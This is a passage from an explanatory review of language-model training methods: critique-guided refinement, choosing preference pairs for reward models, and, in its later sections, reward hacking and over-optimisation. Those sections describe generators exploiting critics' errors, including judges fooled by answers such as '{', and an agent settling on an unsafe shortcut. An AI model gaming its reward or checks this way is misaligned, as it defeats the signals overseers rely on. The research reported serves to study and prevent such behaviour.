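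Zhang and colleagues ran the approach of Xi and colleagues as a baseline, shown in the fourth row of the table. It beat fine-tuning on correct first attempts alone by 1.4 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.0 for Qwen3-8B, far less than the 11 points in the original experiment. The two experiments used different generators, critics and training questions, so it is hard to say why the gain was smaller.

Critique-GRPO added little to the measured training time, 5 GPU-hours on top of 240 for Qwen2.5-7B and 19 on top of 296 for Qwen3-8B. These figures presumably exclude GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's computers. GRPO and Critique-GRPO both train on about eight outputs per question, but Critique-GRPO generates 14 when the first seven are wrong. Letting GRPO sample 14 outputs on those questions would be a fairer test of whether critiques find solutions that more sampling would miss.

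### Entropy and the number of refinements

GRPO's entropy fell sharply at the start of training and approached zero. Dr. GRPO's was higher for the first 50 steps but had also collapsed by about step 150. Critique-GRPO's entropy generally stayed higher, peaking several times before step 200 and then declining. Zhang and colleagues think entropy peaks when refinements differ greatly from the first attempts, and falls again as the generator learns to write such solutions itself.

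They limit the number of refinements because too many make entropy rise out of control. They tried between one and seven initial rollouts for every refinement, and seven gave the steadiest training and the best accuracy. With fewer, entropy rose suddenly late in training and accuracy dropped. The generator wrote the refinements with a critique in the prompt, which makes many of their tokens unlikely without one. Training on a large share of such text pulls the generator away from its usual outputs too quickly.

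As in the maze experiments, higher entropy was not always a good sign. When Qwen3-8B learned from a weaker model's refinements, its entropy was higher than when it learned from its own refinements and critiques, but its average accuracy was lower (65.6 versus 68.1). In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues swapped "correct" and "incorrect" in the critiques, and entropy rose sharply while performance got worse.

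### Learning from several failures at once

Critique-GRPO refines each wrong answer separately, so the generator can't combine the correct parts of different attempts. In the baker's problem, the wrong answer 24 + 9 − 6 correctly subtracts the 6, and the wrong answer 24 − 9 + 6 correctly subtracts the 9, so combining those two steps would give the right answer, 24 − 9 − 6.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes GOLF, a method that puts all the failed answers to a prompt and their critiques into one new prompt. The generator then writes a group of refinements from it. If the original group has no successes, GOLF replaces one failed answer with a successful refinement. It also trains the generator to write better refinements. Varied failures are directly useful because each can contribute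 a different partial idea.

On open-ended chat and writing tasks with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, GOLF averaged 50.2 and Critique-GRPO averaged 40.9. With Qwen3-8B the gap was only 2.3 points. Nearly half of the Llama gain came from one of the six measures, a version of AlpacaEval that adjusts for answer length. GOLF differs from Critique-GRPO both in combining the failures and in training the generator to refine, so we can't tell from these scores how much combining the failures helped. Huang, Cheng and colleagues also report that refinements based on both critiques and other attempts were better and more varied than those based on either alone, which is more direct evidence for combining them.

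The GOLF paper reports higher entropy and pass@k than with GRPO, and about 2.2 times fewer training steps than a baseline that uses scores alone. But GOLF samples a group of refinements as well as a group of first attempts, which roughly doubles the outputs per step. Most of the saving may therefore disappear when measured by outputs sampled.

Other 2026 methods use text to guide another attempt. In *R³L* (2026), the model reflects on an attempt and then retries. *CATPO* (Singh, Dahiya and Goyal, 2026) repairs part of a tree of solutions. The generator writes eight possible first steps, eight continuations of each step, and eight continuations of each of those. When nearly all the branches fail, the program looks for the earliest point from which none succeeds. The generator then criticises the partial solution up to that point and writes four new continuations.

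This should save the generator from rewriting steps that were already correct. However, if every branch fails, every first step has a success rate of zero, so the search always stops at the top of the tree. If the mistake comes later, the critique covers little or none of the text that contains it.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, CATPO averaged 37.5 on four mathematics tests, compared with 35.6 for an earlier tree method and 32.7 for GRPO. The GRPO run sampled only eight answers per question, whereas a full tree can contain up to 24 times as much text. The earlier tree method is a fairer comparison, but CATPO's 1.9-point gain over it also includes the effect of giving more weight to trees with mixed results.

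### A critic that asks for something new

The critics described so far are used to make answers correct. In *Exploration with Principles for Diverse AI Supervision* (Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel, 2023), the critic also judges whether an output is new. A generator writes mathematics questions with solutions, using up to eight existing examples and an instruction to rephrase a question, restructure it, or change its topic or scenario. The critic then checks whether the new question is different enough and whether the answer is right. If either check fails, the critic suggests changes and the generator tries once more.

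Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter model, scored 52.9 on GSM8K and 8.6 on MATH after training on 48,000 examples, compared with 48.1 and 5.9 after rejection fine-tuning on the same number. The generated questions also added more variety to the dataset, as measured by an embedding model. But rejection fine-tuning varies only the solutions to existing questions, so the gain may come from having new questions at all, and none of the ablations removes the critic to test this.

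In a manual check of 100 examples, most questions passed without the critic asking for more novelty. The critic asked for it in 24 cases and accepted 19 of those questions after revision. It also caught 13 wrong answers and missed 7.

In the example that Liu, Zaharia and Abbeel present as representative, the generator wrote a question about saving up for a skateboard. The critic wrongly described it as a question about hats and balls, and suggested using volumes or a different scenario. The generator then wrote a question about the volume of a sculpture, so the comment led to a new kind of question despite the error.

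## Choosing which outputs to send for feedback

Human feedback is slower and costs more than checking final answers with a program or having GPT-4o comment on solutions. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimated that comparing 100,000 pairs of summaries, at five minutes each, would take about four years of full-time work. If the generator writes 16 responses to a prompt, there are 120 possible pairs, and a developer can usually afford to have a person compare only one pair.

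When a person compares two responses to train a reward model, their answer adds almost nothing if the model could already predict it, however different the responses are. Varied sampling therefore helps only if the program picks pairs the reward model can learn from.

### Four ways to pick a pair

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) compares four procedures. Two use an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same judgements from different random starting weights. The models' scores tend to differ where the judgements don't settle the answer.

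| Procedure | What it needs | How it picks two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Passive sampling | The generator | Sample one response, then keep sampling until a second one differs from it |
| Boltzmann selection | One reward model | Score N candidates and draw two at random, favouring high scores |
| Double Thompson sampling | An ensemble | Pick a random member and take the candidate it scores highest, then repeat until a second candidate comes up |
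| Information gain (infomax) | An ensemble | For every pair, have the members predict which response a rater would prefer, and take the pair on which their predictions vary most |

In Boltzmann selection, the probability of drawing candidate n first is

$$q_n=\frac{\exp(r_n/\tau)}{\sum_m\exp(r_m/\tau)}$$

where r is the candidate's score and τ is a temperature. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, the best candidate has a probability of 0.67 at τ = 1 and 0.87 at τ = 0.5. A very high τ gives passive sampling again. Dwaracherla and colleagues got the best results with low values, which favour the top candidates.

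Double Thompson sampling picks a response about as often as the ensemble ranks it best. If it hasn't found a second candidate after 30 attempts, it picks one at random.

### An experiment in which only the reward model learned

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested these procedures with Gemini Nano, a small Google model. The three active procedures chose from 100 candidate responses to each prompt. After every 32 judgements, they updated the reward model, a small network on top of Nano's frozen weights. The ensemble had ten such networks.

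To test a reward model, the researchers had Nano write 100 responses to each of 2,048 new prompts and kept the one that the reward model scored highest for each prompt. They then measured the win rate, which is how often a simulated rater preferred the chosen response to a single ordinary response from Nano. Because the generator never changed, the experiment shows how quickly a critic learns to pick good responses, but not how well a generator learns from that critic.

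Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed only about 3,000 judgements to reach the win rate that passive sampling reached with 30,000. Infomax was very good early on but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that this is because it seeks information even when that doesn't help to find good responses. For example, the members may disagree strongly about which of two nonsensical responses is worse. Infomax could choose that pair, but double Thompson sampling almost never would, because no member would rank either response first.

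### Sixteen responses and a hundred reward models

In March 2026, a Google DeepMind team published a larger experiment that also trains the generator. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used a version of Gemma, Google's open model, with 9 billion parameters and 200,000 training prompts. Another reward model, built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, played the part of the human raters. Their best method repeats these steps for each batch of 64 prompts:

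1. The generator writes 16 responses to each prompt, using top-k sampling with k = 5.
2. Each of the 100 ensemble members predicts, for every pair of responses, the probability that a rater would prefer the first.
3. The program sends the rater the pair whose predictions have the highest variance.
4. The program updates the reward model on the 64 choices.
5. The program updates the generator, using scores from the updated reward model.

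Member m predicts the rater's choice from its scores for the two responses:

$$p_m=\frac{e^{r_m(y)}}{e^{r_m(y)}+e^{r_m(y')}}$$

The ensemble's members all share the 9-billion-parameter network and differ only in the small networks on top of it, so the ensemble adds less than 5% to the parameter count. Each member sums the outputs of two small networks. One learns from the judgements, and the other keeps its random starting weights, which helps the members stay different from one another.

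Asghari and colleagues illustrate the rule with a prompt that asks whether a comment about getting water from vegetables and berries is positive or negative. Among 16 responses, the pair with the lowest variance, "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", differed only in wording, while the pair with the highest variance, "positive" and "Neutral.", differed in meaning.

Suppose there are only three members, and they predict the following probabilities that a rater would prefer the first response:

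| Pair | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive." or "Positive sentiment." | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.0003 |
| "positive" or "Neutral." | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.107 |

A single reward model that predicted the mean would treat both pairs as ties, but the ensemble distinguishes them. All three members predict that raters will split about evenly on the wording, so more judgements would not settle anything. On the second pair, the members' predictions of what raters want differ, so a judgement would help show which prediction is right. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric (randomness in the judgements) and the second epistemic (lack of knowledge).

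Variance is a convenient stand-in for the information that a judgement would provide. If h(p) is the entropy of a choice with probability p, the expected information about which member is right is

$$I=h(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}h(p_m)$$

For the pair that differs in wording, this is less than 0.001 bits. For the pair that differs in meaning, it is 0.35 bits.

If the rater then chooses "positive", training pushes each member to widen the gap between the two scores in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the three members. The member that was most wrong therefore changes most, and the disagreement shrinks. A judgement on the wording pair would push every member by about 0.5, but another rater might well choose the other wording, and training would then push them back.

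Asghari and colleagues produced their examples with the ensemble before training it. An untrained member's score is a random function of the shared network's internal representation of a response, so a high variance mostly means that two responses have very different representations. Early in training, the rule is therefore probably close to picking the most varied pair. The members' disagreement can reflect gaps in what they have learned from raters only after they have been trained on some judgements.

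### Updating continuously and choosing the pair

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms, which makes it possible to see where the gains come from.

| Algorithm | Source of the judged responses | When the generator updates | Pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The original generator | After all the judgements | Two ordinary samples |
| Periodic | The latest retrained generator | Retrained from the start every 25,600 judgements | Two ordinary samples |
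| Online | The current generator | Every 64 judgements | Two random responses out of 16 |
| Information-directed | The current generator | Every 64 judgements | The pair out of 16 with the highest variance |

The last two rows are nearly a fair test of selection. Both algorithms update continuously and sample 16 responses per prompt, so the main difference is which two responses the rater sees. The information-directed version has a slightly more complex reward model, but Asghari and colleagues report that this change did not improve the other algorithms.

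Moving from offline to online training gives the generator feedback on its current outputs instead of its original ones, but its update also uses more of the sampled responses. For each judged prompt, the program trains the generator on the judged pair and on the pair made up of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. It then takes another 64 prompts, samples 16 responses to each, and trains on the two highest-scoring and two lowest-scoring responses. The rater therefore judges uncertain pairs, while the generator trains largely on pairs with clearly different reward-model scores.

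Online training without selection already beat the offline baseline, and selection improved the results further. The paper plots these results as curves but gives no separate figure for either step. In its main result, which compares the first and last rows of the table, the information-directed generator matched the offline one after fewer than 20,000 judgements instead of 200,000. At five minutes per judgement, that is about ten months of work instead of eight years. Only part of this tenfold reduction comes from choosing the pair.

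The saving in judgements does not seem to come from sampling more responses overall. The information-directed method samples about 32 responses per judgement, including those used only to train the generator, while the offline method samples about four. In total, the information-directed method samples roughly 640,000 responses for 20,000 judgements, and the offline method samples roughly 800,000 for 200,000.

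### A small push that prevents collapse

Earlier online algorithms often improve for a while and then get much worse. Asghari and colleagues prevent this with what they call an affirmative nudge. For a pair of responses y and y′, the main part of the generator's update is

$$\Delta\theta=\Big(p(y\succ y')-\tfrac12+\varepsilon\Big)\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

where p is the reward model's probability that a rater would prefer y, and ε is a small positive number. A second term keeps the generator close to a moving average of its recent weights.

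The program applies this formula to each pair in both orders. If p is 0.7 and ε is 0, the better response gets a weight of +0.2 and the worse one −0.2. With ε at 0.02, the weights become +0.22 and −0.18, so rewards slightly outweigh penalties. This ε also makes both responses a little more likely when they are tied.

Without the nudge, the researchers could keep an earlier version of the generator or lower the learning rate, but both gave worse final results. They do not publish ε or explain in detail why the nudge works. One possible explanation is that a penalty makes a response less likely without controlling which outputs become more likely instead. Repeated penalties could then move probability towards text that the reward model has never scored.

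Another possible explanation is that a constant positive score makes the generator drift towards the sampler's distribution. Here the sampler picks each token from the five most likely, so the drift could keep the generator away from very unlikely tokens. If so, it would also make the generator's outputs somewhat less varied, but the paper does not report a measure of variety.

### From a tenfold gain to a thousandfold one

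The paper also projects that the information-directed method would match offline training on a billion judgements after only a million, a gain of 1,000 times. Nobody has run either experiment. Asghari and colleagues fitted this curve to the win rates of both methods and extended it:

$$w(n)=1-\tfrac12\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here n is the number of judgements, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. Setting the two curves equal shows that the gain grows in proportion to n^(k−1), where k is the selective method's b divided by the offline method's b. For the gain to rise from 10 at 20,000 judgements to 1,000 at a million, k has to be about 2.2. If k were 1.8, the gain at a million would be only about 230, so a modest error in the fitted values of b would change the estimate of 1,000 several-fold.

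The projection also extends the offline curve to about 5,000 times the 200,000 judgements in the experiment. The formula assumes that win rates keep approaching 100%, however long training continues. In the 2024 experiment, though, all the win-rate curves appeared to level off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed to the limited capacity of their reward models. The Salt's newsletter review, *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, also finds the measured improvement much more solid than the projection.

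### Simulated raters

Simulated raters make such experiments affordable, but they suit these methods unusually well. The simulator turns two scores into a probability with the same formula that the ensemble members use, then draws a choice at random according to that probability. The reward model's assumptions about how its raters choose are therefore correct from the start. Human raters may use different standards, get tired or take shortcuts. Gleave and Irving mention an earlier project in which labellers under time pressure seem to have preferred summaries that copied sentences from the article, because these were easy to check.

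A simulator also reproduces human judgements imperfectly. The one in the 2024 experiment agreed with about 75% of held-out human judgements of helpfulness. In both DeepMind experiments, the same simulator provided the training feedback and measured the final win rates, so if the generator learned to produce outputs that the simulator overrated, those outputs would raise its measured win rate.

Other researchers can't easily check the 2026 result, because the prompts come from an internal collection and Asghari and colleagues say they do not intend to give enough detail to reproduce their results.

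### Selection without a separate reward model

According to Asghari and colleagues, earlier work on active exploration achieved gains of two to five times, on narrower sets of prompts. Much of this work uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the generator on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) describes the usual loop. The generator writes a pair of responses to each of many prompts, the program ranks the pairs by how useful a judgement of each would be, a rater judges the top ones, and the generator trains on the results.

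Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, choose the prompts as well as the responses. They estimate uncertainty by running the generator several times with random parts of the network switched off, and pick the prompts for which the value of the generator's best response is most uncertain. The rater then compares two responses, the one with the highest optimistic estimate of its value and one chosen at random. The team reports improvements of over 13% against baselines when there are few judgements. They tested three models with up to 8 billion parameters and describe the results as somewhat noisy, because they had the resources for only a few repeated runs.

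*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage in selecting pairs over choosing them at random. Its selection method takes the prompts on which the generator's outputs have the highest entropy, then the pairs with the largest gap between the scores implied by the generator's own probabilities. With the same number of judgements, this method rarely improved win rates, and each cycle of selection and updating took about 20 times as long. It helped one 2-billion-parameter model, which lost much of its general ability in some of the runs with random pairs but kept it with selected ones. The experiments covered only this selection method, which does not use an ensemble, and no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

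Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested the ensemble methods more directly. They took responses from 30 models and had a language model judge the selected pairs. They then used those judgments to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter generator with DPO and, separately, to train a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model on a scale from 0 to 1.

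| How the pair was selected | Generator, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Always a large and a small Qwen model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

For the generator, infomax and double Thompson sampling did worse than random selection. Melikidze and colleagues explain that double Thompson sampling tends to pick two strong responses, which gives DPO little contrast to learn from. Their own methods select pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other. The generator did better when trained on 5,000 to 10,000 such pairs than on 60,000 random ones.

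This gain may depend little on uncertainty. The method in the last row makes no uncertainty estimates and uses no judgements. It simply treats responses from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as better than those from one with 0.6 billion parameters. It produced the best generator in the table but by far the worst reward model. It did much less well with two other training algorithms. Random selection did better with those algorithms than with DPO, but only with large amounts of data.

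These results contradict DeepMind's less directly than they seem to. In DPO, the generator trains on the same pair that was judged, so the pair has to be informative and one output has to be clearly better than the other. Asghari and colleagues' program can send the rater an uncertain pair and then train the generator on clearer ones, because it has a reward model to score them. When they updated the generator without a reward model, it learned much less efficiently.

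Researchers still disagree about which pairs are best even for training a reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for pairs with nearly equal rewards, because these are the most ambiguous. But the ambiguity in some near ties, such as "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", never goes away, and in Melikidze and colleagues' experiment the pairs with large gaps also produced the best reward model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) uses an adjustable setting to determine how often to compare strong candidates with one another and how often to compare the current best with the rival for which the outcome is most uncertain.

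### Tests with human judgements

Before the variance rule was used with language models, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used it to choose short clips of behaviour in simulated robotics and Atari games. The paper reports that the rule made performance worse in some tasks. Gleave and Irving say the same experiments showed better efficiency in about three-quarters of the tasks.

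*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) reports a small test with people. Six users each judged 100 pairs of paths through a maze. When the program trained on 15 judgements from one user, random pairs did slightly better than pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement. When it chose from all 600 judgements, the two methods scored 122.5 and 122.6, while selection by information gain scored 103.6. The researchers think non-random selection becomes more valuable when there are many more pairs to choose from.

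Gleave and Irving ran the most relevant test on language models, using an earlier project's human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Their program repeatedly drew 16 comparisons, picked the one that seemed most informative, and revealed the human judgement. After 4,096 judgements, a 417-million-parameter reward model was no more accurate with the variance rule than with random selection. Thompson sampling and a rule that picked the comparison predicted to be closest to a tie did no better.

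To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained another model on all the judgements and treated its predictions as the truth. The ensemble's disagreement correlated only weakly with its errors (at most 0.36). Gleave and Irving suspect the members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model. The members of DeepMind's ensemble share even more of their weights, although the fixed random networks may make them differ more.

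Gleave and Irving also note that their program could only choose among existing comparisons, so their results may understate the benefit of selection. DeepMind's program chooses from 120 pairs of new responses to the same prompt, so it is more likely to find an informative one. But its judgements came from a simulator, as did those in the 2024 experiment. Mehta, Melikidze, Oh and their colleagues also used models as raters.

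## When wider sampling finds the critic's mistakes

A person's judgements of the generator's unusual outputs can correct the critic. Without them, training makes an unusual output more likely whenever the critic scores it highly, even if the score is wrong. A generator that has learned to follow its critic's feedback, as REFINER's had, will also follow bad feedback. Researchers call it reward hacking when a generator exploits a critic's mistakes, and over-optimisation when its outputs get worse while their scores keep rising.

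### Why the best-scoring output is usually overrated

Suppose an output's score s is its true quality v plus the critic's error e. Quality and error are independent, and both follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The scores then have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 16 outputs scores about 2.5. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for how much of this is real:

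$$\mathbb{E}(v\mid s)=s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(v)}{\mathrm{Var}(v)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}$$

If quality and error have equal variances, each accounts for half of the 2.5. The critic's errors average zero over all outputs, but an output is more likely to get the highest score if its error is positive. GRPO has the same problem because it gives more weight to rollouts that score above the group's mean.

In this example, searching more widely still helps, since the chosen output is 1.25 better than average. But wider sampling may increase the errors more than the differences in quality. Suppose a high temperature produces strange outputs on which the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 2, while quality varies as before. The best of 16 now scores almost 4, but only a fifth of that is quality, so its true quality falls from 1.25 to 0.79. If quality had instead become twice as variable and the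 errors had stayed the same, the true quality would be 3.2. The scores have the same distribution in both cases, so a developer can't tell from the reward spread alone whether exploration is finding better outputs or larger errors.

### When a few errors are enormous

Normally distributed errors are almost never very large. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so a few outputs can have enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows how this can defeat selection by score. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, then as the minimum score for keeping an output rises, the average quality of the kept outputs falls back to the average for all outputs.

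A simple critic with rare but huge errors behaves similarly. Suppose it scores 999 outputs in 1,000 perfectly and adds a huge bonus of random size to the score of the remaining one. The table compares this critic with the one with normal errors by the true quality of the output each critic scores highest.

| Outputs sampled | True quality, normal errors | True quality, rare huge errors | Chance that the top choice is a huge error |
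|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.03 | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 | 1.6% |
| 64 | 1.66 | 2.20 | 6% |
| 256 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 23% |
| 1,024 | 2.30 | 1.17 | 64% |
| 4,096 | 2.57 | 0.06 | 98% |

The critic with rare errors works better for small searches but is useless for very large ones. Testing it on a few hundred ordinary outputs would probably not reveal those errors.

A KL penalty, which keeps the generator close to an earlier model, may not stop it from exploiting the critic's mistakes. Suppose the critic overrates one output in a billion by 1,000 points, and the generator learns to produce such an output 1% of the time. Its average score rises by 10 points, but its KL divergence from the earlier model is only about 0.15 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Picking the better of two samples produces a larger divergence, about 0.19 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that, with heavy-tailed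 scores, a generator can reach any average score with a KL divergence as close to zero as we like.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, though its scores for random tokens were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to matter. These critics therefore seem to have light-tailed errors, but a search can cover only a tiny fraction of possible texts.

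Experiments show that more searching can lower true quality, which would never happen if the critic's errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think it happens because the errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the critic misjudges only middling outputs, so an extremely high score nearly always belongs to a middling output with a large error.

### How true quality rises and then falls

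Gao and colleagues measured this decline with best-of-n sampling, in which the generator writes n responses and the program keeps the one the critic scores highest. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as true quality. They then trained critics with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of this model's comparisons between pairs of responses.

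Best-of-n never changes the generator's weights, but it does change the distribution of the final outputs. The KL divergence from ordinary sampling is

$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

which gives 0.64 nats at n = 4, 3.17 at n = 64 and about 10 at n = 60,000. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, Gao and colleagues found that the gain in true quality follows

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

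The constants α and β depend on the critic. True quality peaks at d = α/2β, and the whole gain disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at a KL divergence of 3 nats, or about 54 samples, losing the whole gain would take about 440,000 samples. Under this formula, sampling moderately past the peak loses little of the gain. The researchers chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

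Independent normal errors would reduce the gain but never reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mostly to outputs unlike those the critic was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, the critic may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Exploration makes unfamiliar outputs more common. In their experiments, larger critics had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced over-optimisation.

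For reinforcement learning, the fitted curve is d(α − β log d). Reinforcement learning took much more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same quality, so a KL limit that is safe for one method can't be used for the other.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with newer models. They trained critics with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and sampled up to 8,192 responses per prompt. At the best n for each critic, the gain in true quality grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. That square root increases by only 40% as M goes from 600 to 300,000. Log M fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. Their theory implies that the KL limit should grow in proportion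 to log M, so a wider search needs a critic trained on far more data.

The decline doesn't always happen. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four possible patterns as the search gets stronger: true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) reports reward hacking on some datasets and steady improvement on others.

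### Varying how often the generator finds an exploit

Best-of-n shows how search strength affects a generator that is already trained. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), Lyu, Zhao and Qin tested something closer to exploration during training. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems, with another language model judging whether each answer was correct. Such judges sometimes accept an answer that consists only of "{" or the words "Thought process:". Each score is either 0 or 1, which limits the size of any error, but the generator can still learn to repeat answers that the judge wrongly accepts.

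For each of 14 such patterns, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the generator produced it and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied these two rates by the 256 rollouts per step to get the pattern's exposure, which is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. To vary how often the generator tried each pattern, they first fine-tuned the generator on data in which 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples contained that pattern.

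The generator learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six and the highest sampling rate in only two. Patterns with higher exposure also took off sooner, usually after a few hundred rewarded exploits. If the judge always accepts a pattern that the generator samples once in 10,000 rollouts, and that rate stays constant, the generator would need almost 20,000 steps to collect 500 rewards. If wider sampling raised the rate to one in 100, it would need about 200 steps.

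This is good evidence for the mechanism but not a direct test of wider sampling, because the extra exploits came from fine-tuning. Without that fine-tuning, only 19 of about 175,000 responses contained any of the patterns, and three control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. Exposure would have needed to be about 70 times higher to reach the lowest level at which a pattern was exploited first. The test of whether larger doses made exploitation more likely narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

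All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard problems, which the original generator had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. When the critic accepts an exploit and the other rollouts in the group are wrong, only the exploit earns a reward, so GRPO gives it a large weight. Hard problems are also where exploration should help most. A false success turns a group with no rewards into a mixed one just as a real success does, so a rise in mixed groups doesn't prove that exploration is working.

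A critic's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. One judge was right 97.9% of the time on a standard test but was exploited in all three of its runs on hard problems. The model it had been fine-tuned from was right 93.3% of the time and was exploited in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted "{" as an answer on 63% of problems, while the less accurate one accepted it on 13%.

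### Varying the entropy

Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, varied the size of an entropy bonus while training models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They detected over-optimisation by having GPT-4o-mini compare the summaries with reference summaries. At the highest learning rate in these runs, the models over-optimised whatever the size of the bonus. At a lower rate, the smallest model improved about as much without the bonus as with it.

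Entropy rose in the runs that over-optimised and fell in the stable ones. This is only a correlation from single runs, and the learning rate could have caused both the rising entropy and the over-optimisation. Still, it suggests that high entropy does not protect against reward hacking. Models trained with a KL penalty stayed stable at the higher learning rate.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports similar trouble with entropy bonuses in small grid worlds where an unsafe shortcut earns a high reward. Small bonuses did not stop the agent from taking the shortcut, and a larger one made its outputs incoherent. Changing the prompt did not prevent the problem either, because the agent still settled on the shortcut after finding it.

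Low entropy doesn't prevent a generator from exploiting the critic either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) compares generators trained with preference penalties of different strengths and then trained further against a learned critic. Those with the strongest penalty had lower entropy, produced outputs less like those the critic was trained on, and exploited it faster. The penalty may have changed more than entropy, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of narrow sampling. The paper's theoretical argument is also doubtful, because it claims that a stronger penalty lowers entropy but cites a property that implies the opposite.

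None of these experiments varied the temperature or the top-p cutoff during training while measuring exploitation, so we can't tell from them how much risk a developer adds by, say, raising the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.2.

### Retraining the critic on what the search finds

Finding the critic's mistakes is useful if someone can then correct them. In the example with rare huge errors, one ordinary output in 1,000 is overrated, but the top-scoring output in a sample of 1,024 is overrated 64% of the time. A person who checks top-scoring outputs would find an overrated one about 640 times as often as a person who checks random outputs. Retraining the critic helps only if the errors share a feature it can learn, such as excessive length.

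Gao and colleagues used their curve for reinforcement learning to predict the benefit. If training covers a distance d in k equal rounds, with a new critic for each round, the total gain is

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Over k rounds, the new critics add βd log k. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from four to eight, so each extra round helps less. Retraining leaves α unchanged, so it doesn't recover the quality lost to random errors. The prediction assumes that α and β are the same in every round.

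Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi tested repeated retraining of the critic in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025). Their generator had 410 million parameters and their main critic had 70 million. A 7-billion-parameter reward model served as the measure of true quality. In each of four rounds, this larger model was used to compare pairs of the latest generator's responses to 1,000 instructions. They then retrained the critic and trained a generator against it with PPO.

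After one round, true quality dropped sharply once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats, and fell below zero on its scale. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence. The gap between the critic's scores and true quality narrowed, although most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and some over-optimisation remained.

The critic trained on data from all the rounds gave the best results, but by the fourth round it had four times as much data as in the first. A critic trained only on the latest round's data is a fairer comparison, because that dataset was no larger than the first round's. This critic also avoided the sharp drop, so judgements of the newer outputs seem to help for reasons other than the amount of data. Wolf and colleagues did not vary how widely the generator sampled, so it is unclear whether more varied outputs would correct the critic faster.

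Correcting the critic did not always fix the generator. The most reliable method restarted each round from the original generator. When training continued from the latest generator, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, partly because its entropy had fallen. Updating the critic continuously, as Asghari and colleagues do, might correct its mistakes before the generator learns to rely on them.

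### When the critic stays fixed

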